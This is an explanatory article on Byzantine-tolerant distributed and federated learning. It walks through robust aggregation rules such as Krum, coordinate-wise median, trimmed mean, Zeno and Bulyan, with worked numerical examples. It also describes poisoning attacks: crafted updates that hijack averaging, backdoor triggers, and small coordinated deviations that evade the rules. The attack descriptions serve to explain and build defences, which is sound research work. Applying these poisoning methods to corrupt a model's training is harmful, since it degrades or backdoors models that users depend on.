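# Byzantine-Tolerant Distributed Learning: From Robust Gradient Aggregation to Backdoor Defences

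## What is Byzantine-tolerant learning, and why does averaging fail?

Byzantine-tolerant learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines, using methods that still work when some of the machines send false results. A model, such as an image classifier or the next-word predictor in a phone keyboard, is a long list of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model makes few errors. In large training jobs, many machines each compute a suggested change to the parameters, called an update. A central server combines the updates into one using a function called the aggregation rule, then sends back the new model. In 2017, when research on the subject took off, the usual rule was the average or some variant of it, but a single machine can ruin an average by sending a false update.

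### One round of training

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The gradient of the loss is a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction makes the model slightly better. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch, whose gradient is noisy but correct on average.

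*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the distributed version with one server and n workers. Each round has three steps.

1. The server sends the current parameters, xₜ, to every worker.
2. Each honest worker i draws its own random mini-batch, computes the gradient on it and returns that vector, Vᵢ.
3. The server applies its aggregation rule F to the n vectors and takes a step against the result: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ). The number γ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

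Honest workers sample independently from the same data, so their vectors are independent and identically distributed (IID) and scatter around the true gradient. If all n workers are honest and F is the average, much of the noise cancels, and the average has one n-th the variance of a single worker's estimate.

This setup does not suit phones, because what people type and photograph is private and a mobile connection is too slow to carry a gradient at every step. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning, in which each machine, now called a client, keeps its own data. In each round of its algorithm, federated averaging, the server contacts a random fraction of the clients. Each of these takes many gradient steps on its own data and sends the resulting model back. The server averages these models,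 giving more weight to clients with more examples. The paper's largest experiment grouped 10 million social-network posts by author, which made more than 500,000 clients, and sampled 200 per round. Federated averaging reached the target accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when each client sent one gradient per round.

The drawback is that honest clients no longer resemble one another, which is called heterogeneity. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds: hospitals that specialise in different diseases have different labels, phones in cities and villages photograph different scenes, and some devices hold more data than others. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case with images of handwritten digits, in which most of the 100 clients held only two of the ten digits. A network that had needed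 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data now needed 229. Heterogeneity also complicates security, because the server cannot inspect the data, and an update that looks nothing like the others may come from an honest client with unusual handwriting. McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that send corrupted updates, but only in a list of practical problems they set aside.

### Where the word comes from, and why the old cure is too expensive

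The term "Byzantine" dates from 1982. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes an army camped around an enemy city, whose generals must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, and a traitor may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, with ordinary unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so three generals cannot tolerate even one traitor.

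In computing, a Byzantine failure is one with no limit on what the failed part may do. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) treats it as the most general type of fault, wider than a crash or a missing or late reply. The conference paper *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and skewed local data as causes, as well as deliberate attacks. A Byzantine worker may send anything, and by convention f is the number of Byzantine workers among the n workers.

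Lamport and colleagues required that all loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors be unable to make them adopt a bad one. They called the second requirement "hard to formalize" and concentrated on the first. Distributed learning with a trusted server focuses on the second, because one machine makes the decision and agreement is automatic. The difficulty is defining a bad update and preventing a few workers from causing one.

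The classical way to make a computation reliable is replication, in which several processors compute the same result and the majority wins. Lamport and colleagues knew of no other way, apart from using components that never fail, and judged the problem "inherently expensive". In distributed training, replication removes the speed gained by having each worker handle a different sample. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), which added robust aggregation to Google's TensorFlow software, that making the workers agree on one estimate wastes most of the computation. The workers could instead vote on an update that one of them proposes, but Blanchard and colleagues saw no way for the others to check that the proposal came from real data.

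*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) establishes the minimum redundancy the server needs to recover exactly the sum that honest machines would have produced, whatever s bad machines send. The system must compute each gradient at least 2s + 1 times on average, because s false answers can tie with s true ones, and a majority requires one more true answer. With 15 workers and s = 2, for example, the server splits the workers into three groups of five, every worker in a group computes the same thing, and the server adds up the three majority answers. The fifteen machines therefore do only as much distinct work as three. At s = 7, all fifteen would have to compute the same gradient.

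Replication can still be worthwhile when only a few machines are bad. Chen and colleagues found their system several times to orders of magnitude faster than rules based on the geometric median, which require heavy computation on the server. But replication needs shared data, and in federated learning no other client has the examples needed to repeat a client's work.

### One worker is enough

So the server has to accept n different vectors, some possibly false, and combine them as they are. Blanchard and colleagues began by proving that no linear rule can do this safely. A linear rule multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results:

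F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

The plain average is a linear rule in which every weight is 1/n. Federated averaging is also linear, with weights proportional to the amount of data each client holds. The lemma is that a single Byzantine worker can make any linear rule output any vector U.

The proof takes one line. Let worker n be the Byzantine one, and let it know what the others are sending. It sends

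Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)

The server multiplies the Byzantine worker's vector by λₙ, which gives U minus all the honest terms. When it adds the honest terms, only U is left. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but only if it knew which worker was Byzantine.

Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters, currently (3, 5), at a learning rate of 0.1. Four honest workers send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.0, 2.0), which add up to (4, 8). The attacker controls the fifth worker and wants the server to step in exactly the wrong direction, so U = (−1, −2). The formula gives 5 · (−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18).

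| | Fifth worker honest | Fifth worker Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the other four updates | (4, 8) | (4, 8) |
| Fifth update | (1, 2) | (−9, −18) |
| Average | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| New parameters | (2.9, 4.8) | (3.1, 5.2) |

The model has moved uphill, and the attacker can do this again every round. Adding honest workers does not prevent it. To reverse the average of n workers, the false update must be about 2n − 1 times as long as an honest one, which is nine times with five workers and 1,999 times with a thousand. A vector that long is conspicuous, so a defence can use its length to counter the attack.

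An attacker must know the other updates to control the average exactly, but can ruin it without knowing them. For example, sending (−900, −1800) drags the average to (−179.2, −358.4), and the honest workers' updates barely affect the result. The lemma rules out any rule with fixed weights, so a tolerant rule has to treat each update according to its contents. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the same paper, does this by picking an update that lies close to its neighbours.

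The lemma covers only rounds in which the Byzantine machine takes part. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) simulated federated learning in which 0.01% of clients sent poisoned updates, and plain averaging still trained a working model. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. They presented this as contradicting the claim that averaging cannot converge with even one compromised client, but it is compatible with the lemma, because sampling can make rounds with a Byzantine client rare. At the scale of McMahan and colleagues' largest experiment, 0.01% of the clients would be 50 devices, and a sample of 200 would include one of them about once in fifty rounds. The honest rounds in between probably repair much of the damage, though the ten-point loss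 on FEMNIST is still large for so few attackers.

### Describing an attacker

The danger of averaging therefore depends on the attacker, and a threat model explicitly states what is assumed about that attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues organise threat models by the attacker's objective, knowledge and capability. It helps to split capability into how many machines the attacker controls and what those machines can do, which gives four parts.

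An attacker's goal may be to spoil the model for everyone or to plant one particular error. Its knowledge can range from nothing to the aggregation rule and every honest update. It controls f of the n machines, and the assumed fraction deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Papers on attacks commonly assume 25%, but Shejwalkar and colleagues calculated that 25% of the clients of Google's Gboard keyboard would be 250 million Android devices. Some attackers can send any vector, while others can only tamper with the data from which unmodified software computes the update.

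*AGGREGATHOR* assumes a pessimistic threat model. The attacker wants to change where training ends up. He has the full training set, sees every honest worker's gradient, and controls a minority of the workers. These workers cooperate over arbitrarily fast connections, have unlimited computing power, and can send whatever he chooses. Damaskinos and colleagues trusted only the server, which Blanchard and colleagues also assumed to be honest.

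The common attack types are named after two of the four parts. Untargeted attacks and backdoors differ in their goal. An *untargeted attack* lowers the model's overall accuracy or stops training from converging; the fifth worker in the table is an example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it, since accuracy drops. A *backdoor* is behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only on inputs containing a particular feature, the *trigger*, while the model works normally on the rest. In the earliest case that NIST describes, from 2017, a small patch in the corner of a picture made a classifier assign the picture to the attacker's chosen class.

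Assessing a backdoor requires two measurements. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite an experiment in which two fake clients caused a model to classify 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s. If we treat being a 1 as the trigger, the attack success rate is 96.2%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy on the other nine digits could miss the attack.

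Attacks also differ in how much freedom the attacker has. *Data poisoning* means corrupting the training examples and then computing the update honestly. An attacker might relabel stop signs as speed-limit signs in one car's data and leave the car's software alone. *Model poisoning* means sending a freely chosen update, such as (−9, −18), that need not correspond to any data. Either method can serve either goal, and a Byzantine worker may do any of this. A rule that limits how far false updates can move the model does not necessarily prevent a backdoor, which may need only a small change in the right place.

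Doubts about the assumed attacker date back to the lemma itself. One of the referees whose reports NIPS published on *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) objected that a third of the workers turning Byzantine "looks like an extremely high failure rate" and voted against the paper. Other researchers had the opposite concern and looked for attackers that the new rules had not allowed for. For every defence since then, it is worth asking which attacker its designers assumed and which attack someone then mounted against it.

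## How did the first robust aggregation rules work?

The first robust aggregation rules date from 2017 and 2018. Some choose a single update from the middle of a cluster, while others take a median or a trimmed average, which statisticians already used to limit the effect of outliers. Both kinds are meant to bound how far a minority of false updates can move the result.

A small example makes the rules easy to compare. Seven workers train a model with one parameter, so each gradient is a single number. Five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04. Two Byzantine workers both send −10. The average of all seven is −14.8 / 7, or about −2.11, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

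### Why the most central update is unsafe

Blanchard and colleagues showed that the obvious rule of choosing the update closest to all the others works against one Byzantine worker but not two. Under this rule, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to every other update and keeps the one with the lowest total.

The total includes distances to remote vectors, which the attackers can place wherever they like. One attacker sends a vector very far away, which pulls the average of all the vectors towards it. The other attacker sends exactly that average. The average of a set of vectors has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to them, so the rule always selects the second attacker's vector.

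Suppose the two Byzantine workers in the example send −65.2 and −10 instead of −10 twice. The seven numbers now average exactly −10. The squared distances from −10 to the others add up to about 3,656, while the best honest value, 0.9, has a total of about 4,488. The server therefore picks −10. By adjusting the first value, the attackers could make the server pick almost any other number they sent as the second.

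A safer method is for the server to examine every possible set of n − f updates and keep the one with the smallest diameter, so a remote decoy no longer helps. But the number of sets grows very quickly. With 40 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the server has to check about 848 million sets in every round.

### Krum

Krum combines the two ideas cheaply. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. It still picks one central update, but it judges each update only by its near neighbours:

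1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update Vᵢ, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. This sum is the score s(i).
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. If there is a tie, the worker with the smallest identification number wins.

With seven workers and f = 2, each update has three neighbours that count.

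| Update | Squared distances to its three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (two workers) | 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| −10 (two workers) | 0, 118.81, 121 | 239.81 |

Krum returns 1.0. The two false updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but each one's score also counts two more neighbours, which are honest updates far away. The decoy trick also fails. If the attackers send −10 and a decoy of −65.2, the decoy is not among the three nearest neighbours of any honest update, and −10 scores about 361, which is too high for Krum to select it.

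With only five workers and f = 2, Krum would score each update by its distance to a single neighbour, so two identical false updates would each score zero, the best possible score. Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, so 100 workers can include at most 48 Byzantine ones. In *Brief Announcement*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues called Krum the first provably Byzantine-tolerant aggregation rule for distributed stochastic gradient descent.

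### What Krum guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues had to define a good output before they could prove anything about a rule. They required the output to point roughly downhill once the server reversed its sign, and not to be excessively long. They could not require it to equal the average of the honest updates, because a server that sees only the updates cannot know that average.

Let g be the true gradient, G an honest worker's noisy estimate of it, and F the output of the aggregation rule. The rule is *(α, f)-Byzantine resilient*, for an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, if two conditions hold whatever the f Byzantine workers send:

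- ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0. Here E means the average over the random mini-batches, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖F‖ʳ stays below a fixed combination of the corresponding averages for honest estimates. This stops rare but enormous outputs from throwing training off course.

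Krum meets this definition if n > 2f + 2 and the honest gradients are not too noisy. Write d for the number of parameters and σ for the typical noise in each, so that √d · σ is the standard deviation of a whole gradient. The second requirement is then

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f)² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ].

The ratio of the left side to the right side is sin α, so noisier gradients weaken the guarantee about direction. For the seven workers, η is about 7.35 and the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.114. If the true gradient is 1, the left side is 0.84, which is less than 1, so the condition holds and α is about 57 degrees. If the noise doubled, the guarantee would no longer apply, although Krum might well continue to work.

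The proof is easy when Krum picks an honest update, because honest updates scatter around the true gradient. It is harder when the chosen update is Byzantine, since that update can be any vector and can depend on what the honest workers sent.

If a Byzantine worker wins, its score is no higher than any honest worker's. The distances between honest updates, which depend only on noise, limit those honest scores, even when some of an honest worker's neighbours are Byzantine. This is because every worker has n − f − 2 neighbours and f + 1 non-neighbours. At most f workers are Byzantine, so at least one non-neighbour is honest, and any Byzantine neighbour is no farther away than that honest one. Since n > 2f + 2, the winner also has at least one honest neighbour, so its low score forces it to lie close to honest updates, and hence to g.

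Blanchard and colleagues compared this to the median. If more than half of a set of numbers are honest, at least one honest number is at or below the median and at least one is at or above it. So a Byzantine number can be the median only if it is within the range of the honest ones.

They used resilience in a single round to derive a result about training as a whole. The loss must be smooth, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and far from the origin the gradient must point roughly outwards. Then the parameters reach a region where the loss is almost flat, meaning the gradient's length is at most η(n, f) · √d · σ. The theorem gives no guarantee about what happens inside that region. Larger mini-batches shrink the region, but slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many examples.

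Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) pointed out in *Zeno* that the gradient shrinks towards zero as training succeeds, while the noise need not. Krum's condition therefore becomes less likely to hold as training improves the model. Blanchard and colleagues had already warned that Byzantine workers could use the noise to bias the server's choice where the condition fails, and they left open whether a better analysis could reduce the factor η.

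### Multi-Krum

Krum also wastes most of the honest work because it keeps only one of the n updates, which loses the noise reduction that averaging brings. Multi-Krum recovers some of that noise reduction by averaging m updates.

In the original version, the server runs Krum, removes the selected update from the list, and repeats until it has m updates to average. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this version is resilient when n is large enough and n − m > 2f + 2. With seven workers and f = 2, that condition rules out selecting a second update. Running Krum m times also multiplies the computation by m, so they suggested a faster variant that computes the scores once and averages the m lowest-scoring updates. They left the proof for this variant open, and later work on it includes a proof from 2026.

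In the example, averaging the five values with the lowest scores gives exactly the honest average, 1.04. However, choosing m = 5 requires knowing that exactly two workers are Byzantine. A referee raised this point in the published NeurIPS reviews of the Krum paper. The Multi-Krum experiment set m to n − f, and the referee asked how anyone would know f and wanted to see other values of m.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, measured how much keeping a single update slows learning. They trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 20 workers and no attackers. Multi-Krum learned as fast as plain averaging, while Krum was among the two slowest rules. The order was similar when six of the 20 workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200, though all the gaps were small. Random vectors of that size are easy to spot, so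 this experiment is a better measure of how much each defence slows learning than of how well it resists attacks.

### The geometric median of means

Two months after Krum appeared, Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, proposed a rule that builds a new vector instead of choosing one that a worker sent. It relies on the geometric median, the point y with the smallest sum of distances to the given points:

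geometric median of V₁, …, Vₖ = the y that minimises ‖y − V₁‖ + … + ‖y − Vₖ‖.

If the formula squared the distances, it would give the ordinary average. Because it does not, a point a million units away pulls the result no harder than a point one unit away in the same direction.

Chen, Su and Xu divide the workers into k equal batches. The server averages the gradients within each batch and takes the geometric median of the k averages. With k = 1 this is the plain average, and with k equal to the number of workers it is the geometric median of the raw updates. Batching reduces the noise in each average, but one Byzantine worker can corrupt a whole batch, so with f Byzantine workers the server needs more than 2f batches to ensure that most contain none.

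Take 100 workers, of whom five may be Byzantine, in 20 batches of five. The attackers can spoil at most five batches, which leaves at least 15 clean ones. Suppose the averages of those 15 all lie within a distance r of the true gradient. A lemma then places the geometric median within C · r of it, where

C = 2(1 − a) / (1 − 2a)

and a is the share of bad batches. With a quarter of the batches bad, C is 3. At 45% it is 11, and as the share approaches one half it grows without limit. Some clean batches may also be bad by chance if they happen to contain unrepresentative data, so in practice the server needs a margin.

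Chen, Su and Xu proved that, with N training examples in total, the final parameters differ from the best ones by an error of order √(df/N). The best possible order without failures is √(d/N), so their bound is larger by a factor of √f, which they suspected a better method or analysis could remove. Training needs only about log N rounds, which matters when phones communicate over slow connections. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so it covers linear regression but not neural networks.

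Their attacker sees all the data and the server's code, and may control different machines in different rounds. It also knows the server's random choices, so averaging a random subset of the updates offers no protection.

### The median and the trimmed mean, one coordinate at a time

The geometric median has no closed-form formula, so the server must approximate it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two simpler rules that treat each parameter separately.

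The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of the n values that the workers sent for each parameter. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* discards a share β of the values for each parameter from the top and the same share from the bottom, then averages the rest. The share β must be at least f/n so that the server discards every Byzantine value if they all lie at one end.

In the example, the sorted values are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The table shows the result of each rule so far on these numbers. For the median of means, k must divide seven and exceed four, so k is seven and each worker forms its own batch. The geometric median of single numbers is their ordinary median, so the median of means gives the ordinary median here.

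| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Divides −14.8 by 7 | −2.11 |
| Krum | Takes the update with the lowest score | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | Averages the five lowest-scoring updates | 1.04 |
| Geometric median of means, k = 7 | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops two values at each end, averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.97 |

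The attackers still lower the result from 1.04 to 0.97, because the trimmed mean discards the two highest honest values along with the two false ones. Sending −10,000 instead of −10 would not lower it further.

Yin and colleagues wanted to know how accurate a robust rule can be. They noted that robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a server that always outputs zero is immune to every attack but learns nothing. So they derived error rates for a fixed amount of data and compared them with a limit that no method can beat.

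The table shows how the distance between the learned and optimal parameters scales for a strongly convex loss when each of the n workers holds h examples. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of parameters.

| Rule | Order of the error | Must the server know a bound on f? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median of means | √(f/n) / √h + 1/√(nh) | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | (f/n) / √h + 1/√(nh) + 1/h | No |
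| Trimmed mean | (f/n) / √h + 1/√(nh) | Yes |
| Lower limit for any method | (f/n) / √h + 1/√(nh) | |

The term 1/√(nh) is the usual statistical error from having only nh examples. The term (f/n)/√h is the unavoidable error that Byzantine workers add. One worker's gradient has noise of order 1/√h. If two possible answers differ by only a small fraction of that noise, the Byzantine workers can send values that make both equally plausible, and no calculation on the server can tell which is correct.

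The trimmed mean therefore matches the limit if β is not much larger than f/n and extreme honest gradients are very rare. The median needs only bounded skewness, a weaker assumption, but has an extra term because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, the terms add up to 0.0020 for the trimmed mean and 0.0021 for the median. With 25 examples each, which is closer to the case of a phone with little data, the sums are 0.04 and 0.08.

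The improvement over Chen, Su and Xu is that the √(f/n) term becomes f/n, which is about three times smaller when 10% of workers are Byzantine. Yin and colleagues also objected that the median of means fails if every batch contains a Byzantine machine. They are right, but using more than 2f batches prevents this, as long as the server has not underestimated f.

They tested their rules on MNIST with Byzantine workers that replaced each label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and then computed gradients honestly. In the previous section's terms, this is data poisoning, and it is much milder than the attacks the proofs cover.

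| Model and share of Byzantine workers | Average, no attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 5% of 40 workers | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Neural network, 10% of 10 workers | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

Both rules prevent nearly all of the damage to the simple model. With the median, however, a single bad worker that only mislabels digits still lowers the neural network's accuracy by about seven points.

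Treating parameters separately helps when faults corrupt different coordinates in different workers' updates, a case Xie and colleagues considered. Errors on a network link can cause such faults. If every update contains one corrupted number, any rule that returns a whole update, such as Krum, fails because it must return a corrupted one. The coordinate-wise median still works as long as fewer than half of the values for each parameter are false.

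Their proofs also put the median's noise requirement in the same form as Krum's, so the two can be compared directly. With 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, the factor η is 14.4 for Krum, 13.1 for the geometric median without batches, and 3.7 for the coordinate-wise median. The gradient's standard deviation may therefore reach about 27% of its length for the coordinate-wise median, against 7% for Krum. The proofs assume these limits, but a rule may still work well outside them. The median also needs less computation. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of workers, while Krum compares every pair, so doubling the workers quadruples Krum's work.

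The coordinate-wise rules do worse in models with many parameters, because an attacker can push every coordinate a little at once, and d small errors combine into one that is √d times as long. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares these rules with estimators that examine all coordinates jointly. If the only assumption is that the honest gradients have bounded variance in every direction, the median and trimmed mean are worse than the best possible rate by a factor of √d, which is a thousand for a model with a million parameters. Yin and colleagues obtained better rates by assuming more about the shape of the gradients' distribution, and they had flagged the dependence on dimension as an open problem. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) uses both rules, on the grounds that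 they are simple, fast and accurate in low dimensions.

### Two routes that avoid comparing updates

All of these rules evaluate each update by comparing it with the others. In 2018, one group instead had several workers compute the same gradient, and another tested each update on data that the server held.

DRACO, the majority-vote scheme from the previous section, takes the first approach. It produces the same model as training without attackers, and it requires no assumptions about noise or the shape of the loss. Despite the repeated computation, training need not be slower than with the alternatives. In *DRACO*, Chen and colleagues timed one round of training for ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on 45 machines, five of them adversarial.

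| Seconds per round | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (no protection) | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 |
| DRACO, majority vote | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 |

DRACO's machines spend nearly 13 times as long computing gradients as machines in an unprotected system. But the whole round takes 68 seconds, compared with 254 for the geometric median, because DRACO's server has far less to do. DRACO's relative lead would be smaller on a slower network, because both methods spend about the same time on communication. It would also be smaller with more bad machines, because each gradient would then need more copies. When one of the 45 machines sent its gradient reversed and 100 times too long, DRACO reached 90% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the geometric median never did.

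Zeno, by Xie and colleagues, takes the second route. The server holds some examples of its own and tries out each update on them. For an update u, current parameters x and learning rate γ, the score is

Score(u) = L(x) − L(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where L is the loss on a few fresh examples and ρ is a small constant. An update scores well if it lowers the loss, and loses points for being long. The server discards the b lowest-scoring updates, with b at least f, and averages the rest.

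Suppose the seven workers are minimising the loss x²/2, the parameter is currently 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The honest update of 1.0 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, while an update of −10 raises it to 2. Zeno with b = 2 discards both false updates and returns 1.04.

Zeno does not need an honest majority. If six of the seven workers sent −10 and the server set b to six, Zeno would still keep the one honest update. In general, a Byzantine update is kept only if it scores at least as well as an honest update it displaces, and an update that lowers the loss that much does little harm. Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers. When 12 of them sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule that avoided catastrophic divergence. With eight, the attack was weak enough that even plain averaging did well, because the reversed gradients were no larger in magnitude than the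 honest ones and the honest majority cancelled them out.

Xie and colleagues estimated that testing updates from 20 workers on four examples per round would take 84 passes over the parameters, compared with 190 for Krum. Getting the test data is a bigger obstacle than the computation. The examples must represent the whole training distribution, and the server must draw them after the updates arrive so that attackers cannot tailor updates to them. This is easy for a company that trains on its own data, but harder in federated learning, which exists largely to keep clients' data off the server.

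### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs for Krum and the medians all assume that honest workers draw from the same distribution. An update far from the rest is then either a rare chance result or false, and discarding it does little harm. In *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such defences, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) include Multi-Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean among the standard rules. They warn that these rules can mistake honest updates for outliers and discard them when clients' data differ strongly. Xie and colleagues had already seen this in the Zeno experiments, where the older rules, especially Krum, did much worse when each worker had a separate part of the data and some workers flipped labels.

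The proofs also assume an honest majority. This assumption is unavoidable for rules that only compare updates, because if half of the workers send one vector and half send another, the updates don't show which half is lying. Most of the rules also need an upper bound on f. The guarantee no longer holds if this bound is set too low, while a bound that is too high makes the rule discard honest updates.

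Low noise also matters because every bound on how far the attackers can move the result is a multiple of the spread of the honest updates, so a false update within that spread is hard to reject. The attackers in these early experiments mostly sent conspicuous updates, such as huge random vectors, or crude ones, such as reversed gradients. None searched for the most damaging update that a given rule would still accept.

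Finally, these proofs show only that training converges. This is a strong result for a bowl-shaped loss, which has a single minimum. But a neural network's loss has many nearly flat regions, some with much better models than others, and Krum's theorem guarantees only that training reaches one of them. Attackers who can influence which one may do serious damage without contradicting the theorem. Bulyan, a rule introduced in 2018, was designed to make such attacks harder.

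## How did small, coordinated deviations defeat those rules?

From 2018, researchers designed attacks in which each false update looks much like an honest one, unlike the huge or reversed vectors of the early experiments. The Byzantine workers all push the model in one agreed direction, by an amount too small for the rule to separate from noise.

### One wrong parameter among a million

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault began this line of work with *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Krum scores an update by its squared distance from the others, summed over all parameters. In a large model, ordinary noise makes this sum so big that a serious error in one parameter hardly changes it.

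Suppose the model has d parameters and the honest noise in each is independent, with a standard deviation of σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². An attacker who knows the true gradient can send it without any noise, which puts the false update at a squared distance of only dσ² from each honest one. That leaves room for an error Δ in a single parameter. The squared distance rises to dσ² + Δ², which is no more than the distance between two honest updates as long as

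Δ ≤ √d · σ.

In a model with a million parameters, an attacker can shift one of them by 1,000 times its normal noise and still look like an honest worker. Several attackers who send identical updates can go further, because the zero distances between those updates lower their Krum scores.

El Mhamdi and his co-authors argued that a proof of convergence is therefore not enough, since an attacker with this much room to deviate can steer training towards a useless model without contradicting Krum's theorem. They showed that the attack works on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

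Their remedy, Bulyan, combines Krum with a coordinate-wise rule:

1. The server runs Krum, moves the selected update to a list, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the list has n − 2f entries.
2. For each parameter, the server finds the median of the listed values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan's second step discards a parameter value that is 1,000 standard deviations from the others, even if the update as a whole is close to the other updates. El Mhamdi and his co-authors proved that Bulyan limits how far attackers can shift each parameter to the order of 1/√d of an update's total noise, where d is the number of parameters. This is roughly the normal noise in one parameter.

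Bulyan needs more workers than Krum, with n ≥ 4f + 3. Its list may contain all f Byzantine updates, so it must be long enough for honest ones to outnumber them. With exactly 4f + 3 workers, the list has 2f + 3 entries, at least f + 3 of them honest, and the server averages three values per parameter. A system of 100 workers can therefore tolerate 24 Byzantine ones, compared with 48 for Krum, and the seven workers of the earlier example can tolerate only one. Bulyan also keeps Krum's requirement for low noise. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives both rules the same factor η. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, η is about 23.5, so the guarantee holds only while a gradient's standard deviation is below about 4% of its length.

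### A Little Is Enough

An error the size of ordinary noise is harmless in one parameter, but attackers can introduce such errors in every parameter at once. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) built an attack on this idea in *A Little Is Enough* and tested it against Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

Suppose the five honest workers in the seven-worker example again send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, but the two Byzantine workers now send 0.9 instead of −10. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. Each of the three 0.9s scores 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while each 1.0 scores 0.02. Krum picks the value with the lowest score, so it returns 0.9.

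| Rule | Two workers send −10 | Two workers send 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.11 | 1.00 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The honest average is 1.04, so Krum's output is now the worst in the column, and the plain average is among the best. The difference hardly matters for one parameter, but the same shift in each of a network's million parameters, repeated every round, can stop the model from learning.

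For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest workers' values, and all its workers send μ + zσ. It can estimate μ and σ from its own workers' data because all workers draw from the same distribution. Unlike the all-knowing attackers that earlier papers assumed, it doesn't need to see the honest workers' values.

To decide how large z can be, Baruch and colleagues asked when the false value would become the median. The Byzantine workers need some honest workers whose values lie even further out, so that together they form a majority. The number they need is

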